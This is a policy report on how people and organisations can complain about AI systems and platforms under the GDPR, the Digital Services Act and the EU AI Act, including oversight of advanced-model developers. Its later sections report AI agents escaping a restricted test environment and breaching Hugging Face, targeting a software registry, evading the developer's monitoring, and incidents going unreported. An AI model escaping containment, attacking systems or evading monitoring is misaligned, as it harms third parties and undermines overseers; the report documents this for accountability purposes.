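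Several people complained to the Polish data protection authority about the use of their images in scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Irish authority worked with its Polish counterpart in 2024 and 2025 while reviewing Meta's plan to detect such advertisements with facial recognition. Meta began using the technology in the EU in March 2025. It compares faces in suspicious advertisements with those of public figures who have agreed to take part, so it does not protect other people, such as a local doctor whose picture appears in an advertisement for fake medicine.

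The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, suits victims of scams better because they do not have to show that the platform misused their data. Under Article 53, any user of a platform can complain to the national coordinator, the authority that supervises platforms in their country, or authorise an organisation to complain for them. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they do not.

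Consumer groups have turned to the DSA over scam advertising because it lets them challenge how a platform checks advertisers and responds to reports, whereas a data protection complaint starts from the misuse of one person's image. But the national coordinator may have to forward a complaint to the country where the platform is based, much as under the GDPR. For the largest platforms, the Commission alone enforces the duty to reduce systemic risks, and a complaint does not oblige it to open a case.

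### The Grok images and the new ban

In early 2026, the press reported that X users could prompt Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which then appeared on the platform. Graham Doyle, deputy commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, told the Irish news site Gript that the regulator had contacted X as soon as the reports emerged. On 17 February, the regulator announced a formal inquiry (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

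The Commission had already opened proceedings against X under the DSA in January. British regulators were also investigating, and criminal proceedings were under way in France, according to GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* (2026). The Irish inquiry concerns whether X had a legal ground to process the personal data in the images and whether it had built data protection into Grok's design, so it addresses sexual abuse only indirectly. *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) noted that the European debate had mostly been about the DSA and the AI Act.

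None of the eight practices that the AI Act originally banned was aimed at fake nude images of real people. The Act's transparency rules require a label on deepfakes, but a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues are passing around such an image of her.

EU lawmakers could close the gap quickly because they were already amending the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus did not ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, but Parliament and the Council added a ban during the negotiations. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Grok is part of a very large platform, so the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban against it.

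The new ban came less than a year after the first reports. In the same period, the Irish authority made no visible progress on noyb's complaint on behalf of Holmen. The harm in sexualised images of children is clear without an access request or statistical test, and hardly anyone was willing to defend them. Few AI harms are that obvious, so the ban is weak evidence that public anger will produce new rules for problems such as biased hiring software.

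### Speed and legal grounds

The table compares people's concerns with the legal grounds that complainants or authorities used. It includes one more noyb complaint, from June 2025, about the dating app Bumble. Bumble sent users' profile data to OpenAI's ChatGPT to generate opening messages. It showed users a banner with an "Okay" button that looked like a request for consent, but Bumble relied on legitimate interest instead.

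| Case | Main worry | Legal ground | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, date of birth | False data that nobody can correct | Accuracy, right of access | Pending in Ireland |
| ChatGPT, Holmen | Damage to his reputation | Accuracy | Pending in Ireland |
| Meta's AI training | Use of posts without permission | Lack of consent | Training under way; six complaints lost, five pending |
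| X's training of Grok | Use of posts without permission | Lack of consent | Complaints pending; Irish inquiry opened in 2025 |
| Bumble | Use of intimate profiles without permission | Lack of consent, misleading information | Pending in Austria |
| Clearview | Facial surveillance | Unlawful use of biometric data | Fines unpaid; criminal complaint filed |
| Whitebridge | Damaging false profiles | Right of access, accuracy, no legal basis | Lithuanian investigation |
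| Replika | Emotional harm to children | No legal basis, no age check | €5 million fine |
| Scam advertisements | Fraud | Misuse of images; platform duties under the DSA | Facial recognition in use since 2025 |
| Grok images | Sexual abuse | Unlawful processing, poor design | Irish inquiry opened in 2026; ban in the AI Act |

Results came fastest when an authority could act without first deciding whether the company had broken the law, as with Italy's temporary ban, the Irish court application against X and Meta's pause. Each also put pressure on a company when it had reason to avoid delay, because it was about to train a model or wanted to keep a popular product available. The complaints about ChatGPT's false statements put no such time pressure on the company, and the product stayed on the market while authorities transferred the files between them.

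It also helped if the first authority to act could keep the case. The Garante could ban ChatGPT within ten days because no other authority had the lead yet. Lithuania could investigate Whitebridge within a month because it had jurisdiction over the company. Press coverage led the Irish authority to give the Grok images higher priority, but coverage could not make up for a lack of jurisdiction. Holmen's story also made international news, yet his case took three months to reach the Irish authority.

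Quick results usually left the legal question open. X and Meta made concessions before anyone had ruled on whether they could train AI models on people's posts, so the next company was free to try the same thing. A full investigation could have settled the law, but by then the posts would probably have been used for training.

In about half of the ten cases, the legal ground is close to what people were worried about. Someone who does not want Meta to use her posts can say exactly that in a complaint about consent. In the other half, including the cases of Holmen, Replika and the Grok images, complainants and authorities had to describe a ruined reputation, emotional harm or sexual abuse as a fault in data processing. This is often the only practical route, and it brings cases before an authority that can impose large fines.

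The legal ground of a complaint limits the remedy it can win. OpenAI might satisfy the accuracy rule by deleting one story about Holmen, without anyone deciding how often a chatbot may invent crimes. Noyb's Swedish complaint against Swedbank has the same weakness. The bank sets a customer's mortgage rate automatically and refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. The customer has only a general suspicion of an error, so noyb complained about the refusal. If he wins, he will get an explanation of his rate, but he would need a separate claim to get it lowered.

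## The complaint routes in the EU AI Act

To challenge Swedbank's refusal to explain a mortgage rate, noyb needed a customer whose data the bank had processed. Under the AI Act, anyone may complain about how a company builds or uses an AI system, regardless of whose data went into it. But complainants can expect much less from the authority afterwards, and they usually have no formal right to complain about a general-purpose model rather than a system built on it.

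### Article 85 and the GDPR

Article 85 allows complaints from "any natural or legal person having grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A legal person can be a company, a charity or a trade union. Complainants need no specific interest or legal standing, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

This helps people who find a fault that hasn't harmed them. An engineer who discovers that a lender's scoring program is biased can only send a tip to a data protection authority, but she can file a complaint under Article 85. An organisation that has tested a hiring tool with fictitious applications can also file one, without first finding a rejected applicant. A dispute like the one over noyb's trainees is also unlikely, because an organisation that complains in its own name needs no mandate.

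The authority has few duties in response to a complaint. It must take the complaint "into account" when it carries out market surveillance (authorities' checks on products already on sale), and it handles the complaint under its own procedures. In product safety law, a complaint is mainly information about a product, much like an accident report, and the authority does not have to settle it as a dispute between two parties.

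| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | A person whose own data someone processes | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach |
| Duty to investigate | "To the extent appropriate" | Only a duty to take the complaint into account |
| Information owed to the complainant | Progress and outcome | None in Article 85; national procedures may add some |
| Right to a decision | In principle, though practice varies; guaranteed for cross-border complaints lodged from April 2027 | No |
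| Representation by an organisation | With a mandate, or without one where national law allows it | No mandate needed, since the organisation can file in its own name |

The history of the Act explains much of the right-hand column. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* that the original proposal contained no rights for people affected by AI, and that civil society groups campaigned to add some. Lawmakers apparently saw little need for more, reasoning in *Recital 170* (European Commission), an explanatory passage of the Act, that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That was optimistic, given how long complainants have waited under the GDPR.

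An authority that leaves a GDPR complaint unanswered for years risks breaking the law, but under Article 85 of the AI Act the same silence may be lawful unless national rules require a reply. Iwańska and colleagues therefore urged organisations to press national authorities to give complainants feedback. The Hermes Center, which filed the Italian complaint against Clearview, wants Italy to go further. *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, which Sacchetto and Carrer wrote for the center and The Good Lobby Italia, proposes a standard national procedure modelled on the GDPR's. Complainants would identify themselves, describe the facts, name the rule and attach evidence. The authority would then investigate, and complainants could appeal against its decision. Article 85 does not prevent countries from adopting such rules, but if only some do, complainants' rights will depend on which country handles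 the complaint.

A right to complain without a victim is only useful to someone who has another reason to suspect a breach. The EU's public database of high-risk systems could provide one. A provider whose system falls in a listed area, such as hiring, can decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid most of the duties, but it must register that decision in the database. Iwańska and colleagues suggested that organisations search the database for unjustified exemptions and complain about them. The AI Omnibus has since made this harder by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is in use from those entries. Organisations will still see which exemption a company has claimed, but they will have to work out why the company thinks it qualifies.

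### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets people ask why a deployer, such as an employer or a bank, made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the listed high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly serious way, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

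Iwańska and colleagues read the right to an explanation in Article 86 as wider than the GDPR's, because it appears to cover decisions that a human made with the help of AI. If software ranks 300 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten, the employer might argue that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply because a person made the decision. That argument would not help the employer under Article 86. However, EU or national law can restrict the right, and Iwańska and colleagues expect such restrictions mostly in policing and migration.

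Almost nobody can use Article 86 yet. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer can answer that its hiring tool is not yet legally a high-risk system.

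Even after that date, older systems whose design has not changed significantly seem to be exempt from Article 86 as well. An applicant rejected by a private employer in 2028 may therefore get an explanation if the employer bought a new tool, but not if it kept the old one.

When the right does apply, it should help people identify the cause, the step at which many complaints fail. An applicant who learns that a particular tool scored her low for a gap in employment can cite that in an Article 85 complaint, although she still won't know how the tool scored anyone else.

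### The AI Office's public tool

Complaints about systems that the AI Office alone supervises can be made through a web form called the AI Act Complaint Tool. According to the European Commission, complainants must give their names and contact details, state the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. They may write in any official EU language and attach documents. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says users can include consumers, companies and public interest organisations.

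The complainant gets a reference number, and the AI Office tells her if the complaint falls outside its remit. If she has agreed in advance, the office may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights. It is not required to do so, and a misdirected complaint can come back to the sender. The GDPR is stricter and requires a data protection authority to forward a complaint that belongs elsewhere.

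Only insiders can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool. American research on workplace complaints suggests that having to give her name would deter a worker from complaining about her employer's AI monitoring. Article 85 has an advantage over the GDPR here, because a trade union can complain for itself and leave its members' names out. A non-profit that represents someone under Article 80(1) of the GDPR must name her, since the complaint is hers.

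A complaint allows the AI Office to use its powers before it formally opens an investigation. These powers include requesting information, inspecting premises and ordering access to a system. The Office does not have to use them, and the Omnibus sets no deadline for answering a member of the public.

The AI Office can also end a case by making a company's promises binding. This resembles the amicable resolutions that ICCL criticised in Ireland, but the office must publish the decision, so competitors and other complainants can read what the company agreed to do. If the company breaks its promises, the office can reopen the case and impose a fine. Fines go to the EU budget, but the office may reclaim the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. Ireland's authority gains nothing from a successful case, so it has more reason to avoid expensive ones.

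The detailed procedure is not final. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the Commission for stronger protection of third parties who provide information. The Commission's response matters to complainants because a company under investigation has a right to see the file, apart from confidential material.

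### Who can complain about a model

The public tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. Only downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models, have a formal right to complain about such breaches. Safety researchers, charities, novelists whose books went into the training data, and people harmed by a model have no such right.

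This is the largest gap in the AI Act's complaint system because, for models with systemic risk, those duties include the evaluations and safety measures meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The Commission's reading fits the structure of the Act. Article 85 directs complaints to "the relevant market surveillance authority", and those authorities supervise systems. The Commission enforces the rules on models under a separate section of the same chapter, where Article 89(2) gives a right of complaint only to downstream providers. The wording of Article 85 is slightly open to argument, because it refers to infringements of the regulation as a whole and doesn't exclude the rules on models. But anyone who wanted to overturn the Commission's reading would probably have to go to court.

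Outsiders can still write to the AI Office, which can open a case on its own initiative. A panel of scientific experts can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert, but a letter from a member of the public doesn't have that status.

The route for companies opened on 31 July 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks the company to email a signed form. The company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. It may also attach supporting evidence. The developer must already have placed the model on the EU market, so the channel does not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

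A company that uses the channel accuses its own supplier by name. PPC Land found in the channel's privacy statement that the Commission keeps personal data in these files for ten years after closing a case. The accused developer can access the file as part of its defence. PPC Land concluded that filing would be a commercial decision as much as a legal one. A start-up that depends on one developer's model might reasonably worry that a complaint would affect the prices it pays, its early access to new versions and the support it gets when something breaks.

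The company's benefit from a complaint depends on the duty involved. Article 53 entitles it to information about the model's capabilities and limits, which it may need to meet its own legal obligations and answer customers' questions. PPC Land points out that until now a dissatisfied company could rely on little besides its bargaining power. A complaint about missing documentation therefore seems plausible, especially from a company that has already asked for it several times.

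The incentive to complain is much weaker for systemic risk. A company that sells contract-drafting software gains almost nothing if its supplier tests more carefully whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Everyone shares the benefit, as with the safety complaints that Grittner and Johnson describe as a public good, while the company bears the whole burden of the dispute. The company is also unlikely to know what tests the developer ran. If the complaint succeeded, the AI Office might restrict or withdraw the model that the company's product runs on.

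Some companies have more reason to file a complaint. A company that is about to change suppliers risks less by complaining. A rival developer that also sells a product built on the model might want to cause trouble for its competitor, though the AI Office would presumably notice the motive. Publishers have a strong interest in the copyright rules, and those that run a chatbot for their readers on someone else's model may qualify as downstream providers.

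A campaign group could try to qualify in the same way, by building a simple chatbot on the model and offering it to the public. Under the Act, someone who supplies a system free of charge still counts as a provider, and the Commission's page does not restrict the channel to businesses. The tactic would resemble noyb's use of trainees to visit websites, and it would invite the Belgian authority's objection that the complainant had created the conditions artificially. The European Data Protection Board rejected that objection partly because a broad concept of abuse could restrict the fundamental right to data protection. A chatbot's owner could not rely on that right so easily. The group would also need evidence of what the developer had failed to do.

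### How Article 75 divides the cases

Anyone complaining about an AI system must first find the right authority. Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, makes the AI Office solely responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions, and for systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. Under the amended text, a company cannot avoid oversight by the AI Office by having one subsidiary make the model and another the product.

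The AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If an employer uses ChatGPT to sort CVs in 2028, a complaint that OpenAI built the product badly would go to the AI Office, while a complaint that the employer used it without proper human oversight would go to a national authority. An applicant who doesn't know which company was at fault may have to complain to both authorities.

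The official guidance can also mislead her. PPC Land reported that the web page for the public tool leaves out one of the exceptions, which covers certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A customer who relied on the page could send a complaint about her bank's own system to Brussels when it should go to a national authority.

None of those exceptions applies to platforms. The category now includes ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Under the Omnibus, however, the starting point for systems on platforms is the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate, but it may well read those documents first.

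National authorities have a stronger position than the public when asking the AI Office to act. If an authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach by a company under the office's supervision, it can ask the office to assess the matter. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it does use them, it must report major developments and the outcome.

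An organisation that wants a reasoned answer from the AI Office could therefore take its evidence to a sympathetic national authority and ask it to send the request. The authority can refuse, and it would tell the organisation only as much as confidentiality and its own procedures allow. The advantage of this route is its four-month deadline, which direct complaints lack. The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, which is a problem in countries without one.

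### Which countries are ready

By 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had a bill pending, had announced a choice or had appointed one authority, and the other six had appointed no authority.

The two kinds are market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify systems before sale. Complainants need only a market surveillance authority, so the count is a poor guide to where someone can complain. Spain, for example, is in the middle group only because it has yet to settle on a notifying authority. Its supervisory agency for AI has existed since 2023, so people there have somewhere to send a complaint.

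Other counts are more encouraging. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping published on 1 September, found 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. The mapping includes Belgium's telecoms regulator, although the Future of Life Institute had found in June that Belgium had not yet appointed anyone. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, counts almost fifty times as many of these authorities, probably because it includes every body that checks products of any kind.

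None of these totals measures whether an authority has enough staff to read the complaints it receives. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works has warned that authorities without powers and resources cannot carry out their legal duties. By June 2026, the Austrian government had set up an advice desk for the AI Act but no market surveillance authority.

Three of the countries with designated authorities show how different "ready" can look to a complainant:

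- Finland's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It divides the work among existing regulators, with the transport and communications agency as the point of contact.
- Ireland designated 15 existing bodies, and its government described the country as one of the few that were fully ready, in Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025). A new national AI office was to coordinate them from August 2026.
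- Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications.

A rejected job applicant in Cyprus has one body to complain to, while an applicant in Ireland may have to work out which of 15 bodies covers recruitment. However, that body should know more about employment than a telecoms regulator does. Cabas Arráiz found that two-thirds of the countries mapped had chosen to divide the work among several bodies.

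Hungary also counts as ready, but its market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, and the Act requires authorities to work independently and impartially. The Hungarian decree appears to require someone who thinks police facial recognition breaks the Act to complain to a minister in the same government that is responsible for the police. They could instead go to Hungary's data protection authority, the only body the country has named to protect fundamental rights under the Act.

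All 27 states have named such bodies, which include equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities. Belgium has 20 and Austria 19. These bodies could help complainants because Article 77 lets them obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act. But under the Omnibus they must now request those documents from the market surveillance authority. Belgium's 20 bodies had no such authority to ask in June 2026, so they could not get the documents unless other laws allowed them to approach the company directly.

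Denmark had the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute lists it as ready, because a law in force since August 2025 designated its digital government agency, its data protection authority and its court administration. Yet when the transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the responsible ministry said Denmark was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed with the March election. Perhaps the earlier law named the authorities without giving them this task.

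Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies could not postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year, as the ministry had done with its bill.

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that fails to designate an authority. These procedures usually take years, so they do little to help someone with a complaint now.

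### The first complaints

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often people use these routes, because the AI Office handles complaints confidentially. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, but a complaint that never leads to proceedings may leave no public record.

One early complaint that became public was made against the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It concerned the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps model developers show that they comply with Articles 53 to 55. The complainant was worried about the requirements for reporting energy consumption. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, asked the Commission to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code, and called for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

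The complainant also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, which would have given it general validity across the EU. In July the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to do that, so this part of the complaint could no longer succeed.

The case shows that someone who cannot complain to the AI Office about a model's developer may be able to complain to the Ombudsman about how the Commission applies the rules. But the Ombudsman cannot fine the developer or force the Commission to investigate it.

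### Three complaints followed through

#### An unlabelled deepfake in Denmark

Suppose that in August 2026 a Danish company publishes a video in which a well-known doctor appears to recommend its vitamin pills. The doctor never said any of it, and the video has no label. A viewer wants to complain.

The company used an AI system to make the video, so it is a deployer and had to disclose that the video was artificial. A national authority is responsible, but Denmark had not yet decided which one. The AI Office's tool would not help, because the office does not supervise ordinary deployers and could at most refer her complaint to the Danish authority she could not find.

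She might do better with a complaint about the company that made the video generator. Providers of such systems must put a machine-readable mark on their output, and the AI Office is responsible for enforcing this if the provider also built the underlying model. She would have to test the generator herself, because a mark can disappear when someone edits or uploads a video. If the generator was on the market before August, she would also have to wait until 2 December, because the duty did not apply to older systems before then. A successful complaint could lead to marks on all the generator's future videos, but the advertisement would stay online. To have it removed, the doctor could use the GDPR, and the viewer could report the video under the Digital Services Act.

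If a private individual had made the video for fun, there would be no deployer to complain about, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use.

#### A banned practice on a large platform

Suppose an image generator built into a very large social network still produces fake nude pictures of real people after the new ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. A women's rights group in Portugal wants to stop it.

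The route is clearer in this case because the generator is part of a very large platform, which makes the AI Office responsible for its provider. The group can file in its own name and in Portuguese. No victim has to come forward, which matters when a complaint could draw more attention to the pictures.

For the ban to apply, the group has to show either that the provider intended the system to make such pictures, or that the system makes them in a foreseeable and reproducible way and lacks reasonable safeguards. A single picture could result from a rare failure, so the group's best evidence would be a record showing that the same method of getting past the filters keeps working, along with the dates of user reports that the provider did not act on. Under the Omnibus, providers are expected to correct reported misuse, so earlier reports to the platform strengthen the case.

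After that the group has to wait. The AI Office might demand information within days, begin with the platform's existing risk assessment, or do nothing and give no reason. If the group hears nothing, it could take its evidence to the Portuguese authorities and ask them to send a formal request, which would start the four-month period. As of June, however, Portugal had announced its choice of market surveillance authority but, according to the Future of Life Institute, had not completed the designation.

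The AI Office would have good reasons to take up this case, because the evidence is easy to check, the harm is serious and lawmakers addressed it only recently. The group could not use the same complaint against the people who made the pictures, because the Act does not cover private users. The police would have to deal with them under criminal law.

#### A missing risk assessment for an advanced model

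In the last example, a researcher at a European university reads the safety report a developer published with its newest model. The report covers cyberattacks in detail but contains nothing about loss of control, one of the systemic risks the developer has to assess. She suspects the developer skipped that assessment.

She cannot use the public tool for her complaint because the duty is in Article 55. National authorities have no power over models, and the other channel is only open to downstream providers, which she is not. She can write to the AI Office, but it may not follow up.

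She could instead look for a company to file the complaint. Suppose a small firm that sells tutoring software built on the model agrees to help. It can easily show that it qualifies, and the gap in the published report gives it a reason to complain. But the gap does not prove that the developer skipped the assessment, since it may have kept the results private. Only the developer's staff would know, and they have the whistleblower tool. The AI Office can demand the assessment from the developer, but the firm cannot force it to. By complaining, the firm also accuses the supplier that its whole business depends on.

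Being directly harmed by a model would not improve anyone's standing to complain. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Uuk cites a New York Times report that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The attack did not give Hugging Face a right to complain under Article 89(2). Hugging Face would first have had to build a product on an OpenAI model, and even then it could have complained only about a model that OpenAI had already placed on the EU market.

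## How the safety duties of advanced model developers are policed

A researcher who suspects that a developer skipped a risk assessment has no formal right to complain, since the AI Office's public tool excludes Articles 53 to 55. A case about the safety of an advanced model usually has to start with the AI Office's own questions, an incident report from the developer, an alert from the scientific panel, a tip from an employee, or news coverage of a problem.

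### The duties in brief

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) places the current flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic above that threshold.

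The voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures, and both companies have signed it. A signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysing how people use a model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

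Participants at the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider releasing unsafe models if its competitors have begun releasing them. The office said that developers could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and safeguards. Without that limit, one company's breach could loosen the rules for all the others.

### Questions from the AI Office

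On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

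Virkkunen did not name the companies that had received safety questions. She said the office had left some developers out because it had been in close contact with them for months. That may be a sensible use of a small staff, but outsiders can't tell which companies have answered formal questions and which have only talked to officials.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but companies have to answer them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer. Euractiv describes a second request as the step before such a fine. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself, order the company to take specific measures and fine it for breaching the Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before August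 but considers that period over.

These requests are what McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight. But the company supplies the answers, so the office won't catch a false or mistaken one unless it has something to check it against.

### Incident reports from developers

A developer must report a serious incident "without undue delay", along with possible measures to correct it. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

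The Act is less clear about how bad an incident has to be to count as "serious". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* compares three incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI reported the breach of Hugging Face. It did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board, or that they had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" rather narrowly.

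Developers have good reason not to report incidents, because a report invites questions from the regulator and staying silent has no consequences unless someone else finds out. The Commission warned the industry in September 2026 to take reporting seriously, but it can't punish developers for failing to report incidents it never hears about.

Even an honest developer can report only what it notices. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reports, from a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August, that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the behaviour that led to the breach of Hugging Face. Staff discovered the behaviour about two months after it began, and only because an unrelated outage made them look.

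### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert on the second ground can make Article 55 apply to a model that its developer has treated as less capable.

The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion. It must describe the facts, explain its concern and identify a contact at the developer. The AI Office may then use its investigative powers but does not have to, and it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it does. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if the panel needs it for its own work.

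Because the risk must be "concrete", alerts are more useful after an incident than before one. The panel can easily describe the risk from a model that has just broken into another company's systems. A gap in a published safety report, like the one that worried the researcher, shows only that nobody outside the company knows whether the risk exists. The researcher could write to a panel member, who might persuade the others to ask for the missing assessment.

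Article 90 does not require the Commission to announce an alert, so the panel may have sent some without the public knowing. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, explained the panel's role to another advisory body in November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. That meeting also reviewed recent AI incidents.

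### Tips from insiders

An employee may be able to confirm what a researcher only suspects. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use the anonymous whistleblower tool. Unlike the public complaint tool, it accepts reports about general-purpose models, so an engineer can use it to report that the developer never ran the assessment for loss of control. The AI Office would then know which document to demand.

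Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive bans dismissal, demotion and other retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If the case goes to court, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. People who report anonymously are still protected if the employer later identifies them.

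Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so it will be most useful to people who work in the EU. An engineer at the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly have to rely on American whistleblower laws or on staying anonymous. Even an anonymous report might identify her if it describes a meeting that only six people attended.

Euractiv reports that several current and former employees have nevertheless voiced concerns about AI risks in public. People willing to do that might also send evidence to Brussels. The tool's value will depend on whether they know it exists and trust the office to act.

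### News reports and letters from outside

Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public when they published their findings in September, about four months after it happened. They reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

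Within a week of the researchers' findings, OpenAI disclosed other cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Critics had raised other concerns at the same time, so the findings may not have been the only reason. Like noyb with cookie banners, the researchers found a problem that the company had not reported, and they did not need a formal right to complain.

The AI Office is free to ignore such findings. Anyone who sends it confidential evidence also takes some risk, because the company may later see the file.

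On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on these procedures. They cover access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Companies would see the file only through outside advisers. That might keep a source's documents away from the executives accused, though not from the company's lawyers. The Future of Life Institute, which asked for stronger protection of third parties, broadly supported the draft's safeguards on access to the file.

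The draft applies only to investigations of AI systems, not to proceedings over Article 55. Someone with evidence that a model's safety tests are missing would therefore not benefit directly, even if the Commission accepted the institute's advice.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Hugging Face noticed an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent without any help. On 16 July 2026, it announced that it had contained the attack and told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions but could not identify the model behind them.

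Felstiner and colleagues would say that Hugging Face had named its injury but could not yet blame anyone for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported. Only OpenAI could confirm his suspicion, and it did so five days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
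| 21 July | OpenAI says that models it was testing had caused it |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that they are in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers over models begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| October | News outlets report requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| November | Newsletter reports further questions to both companies |

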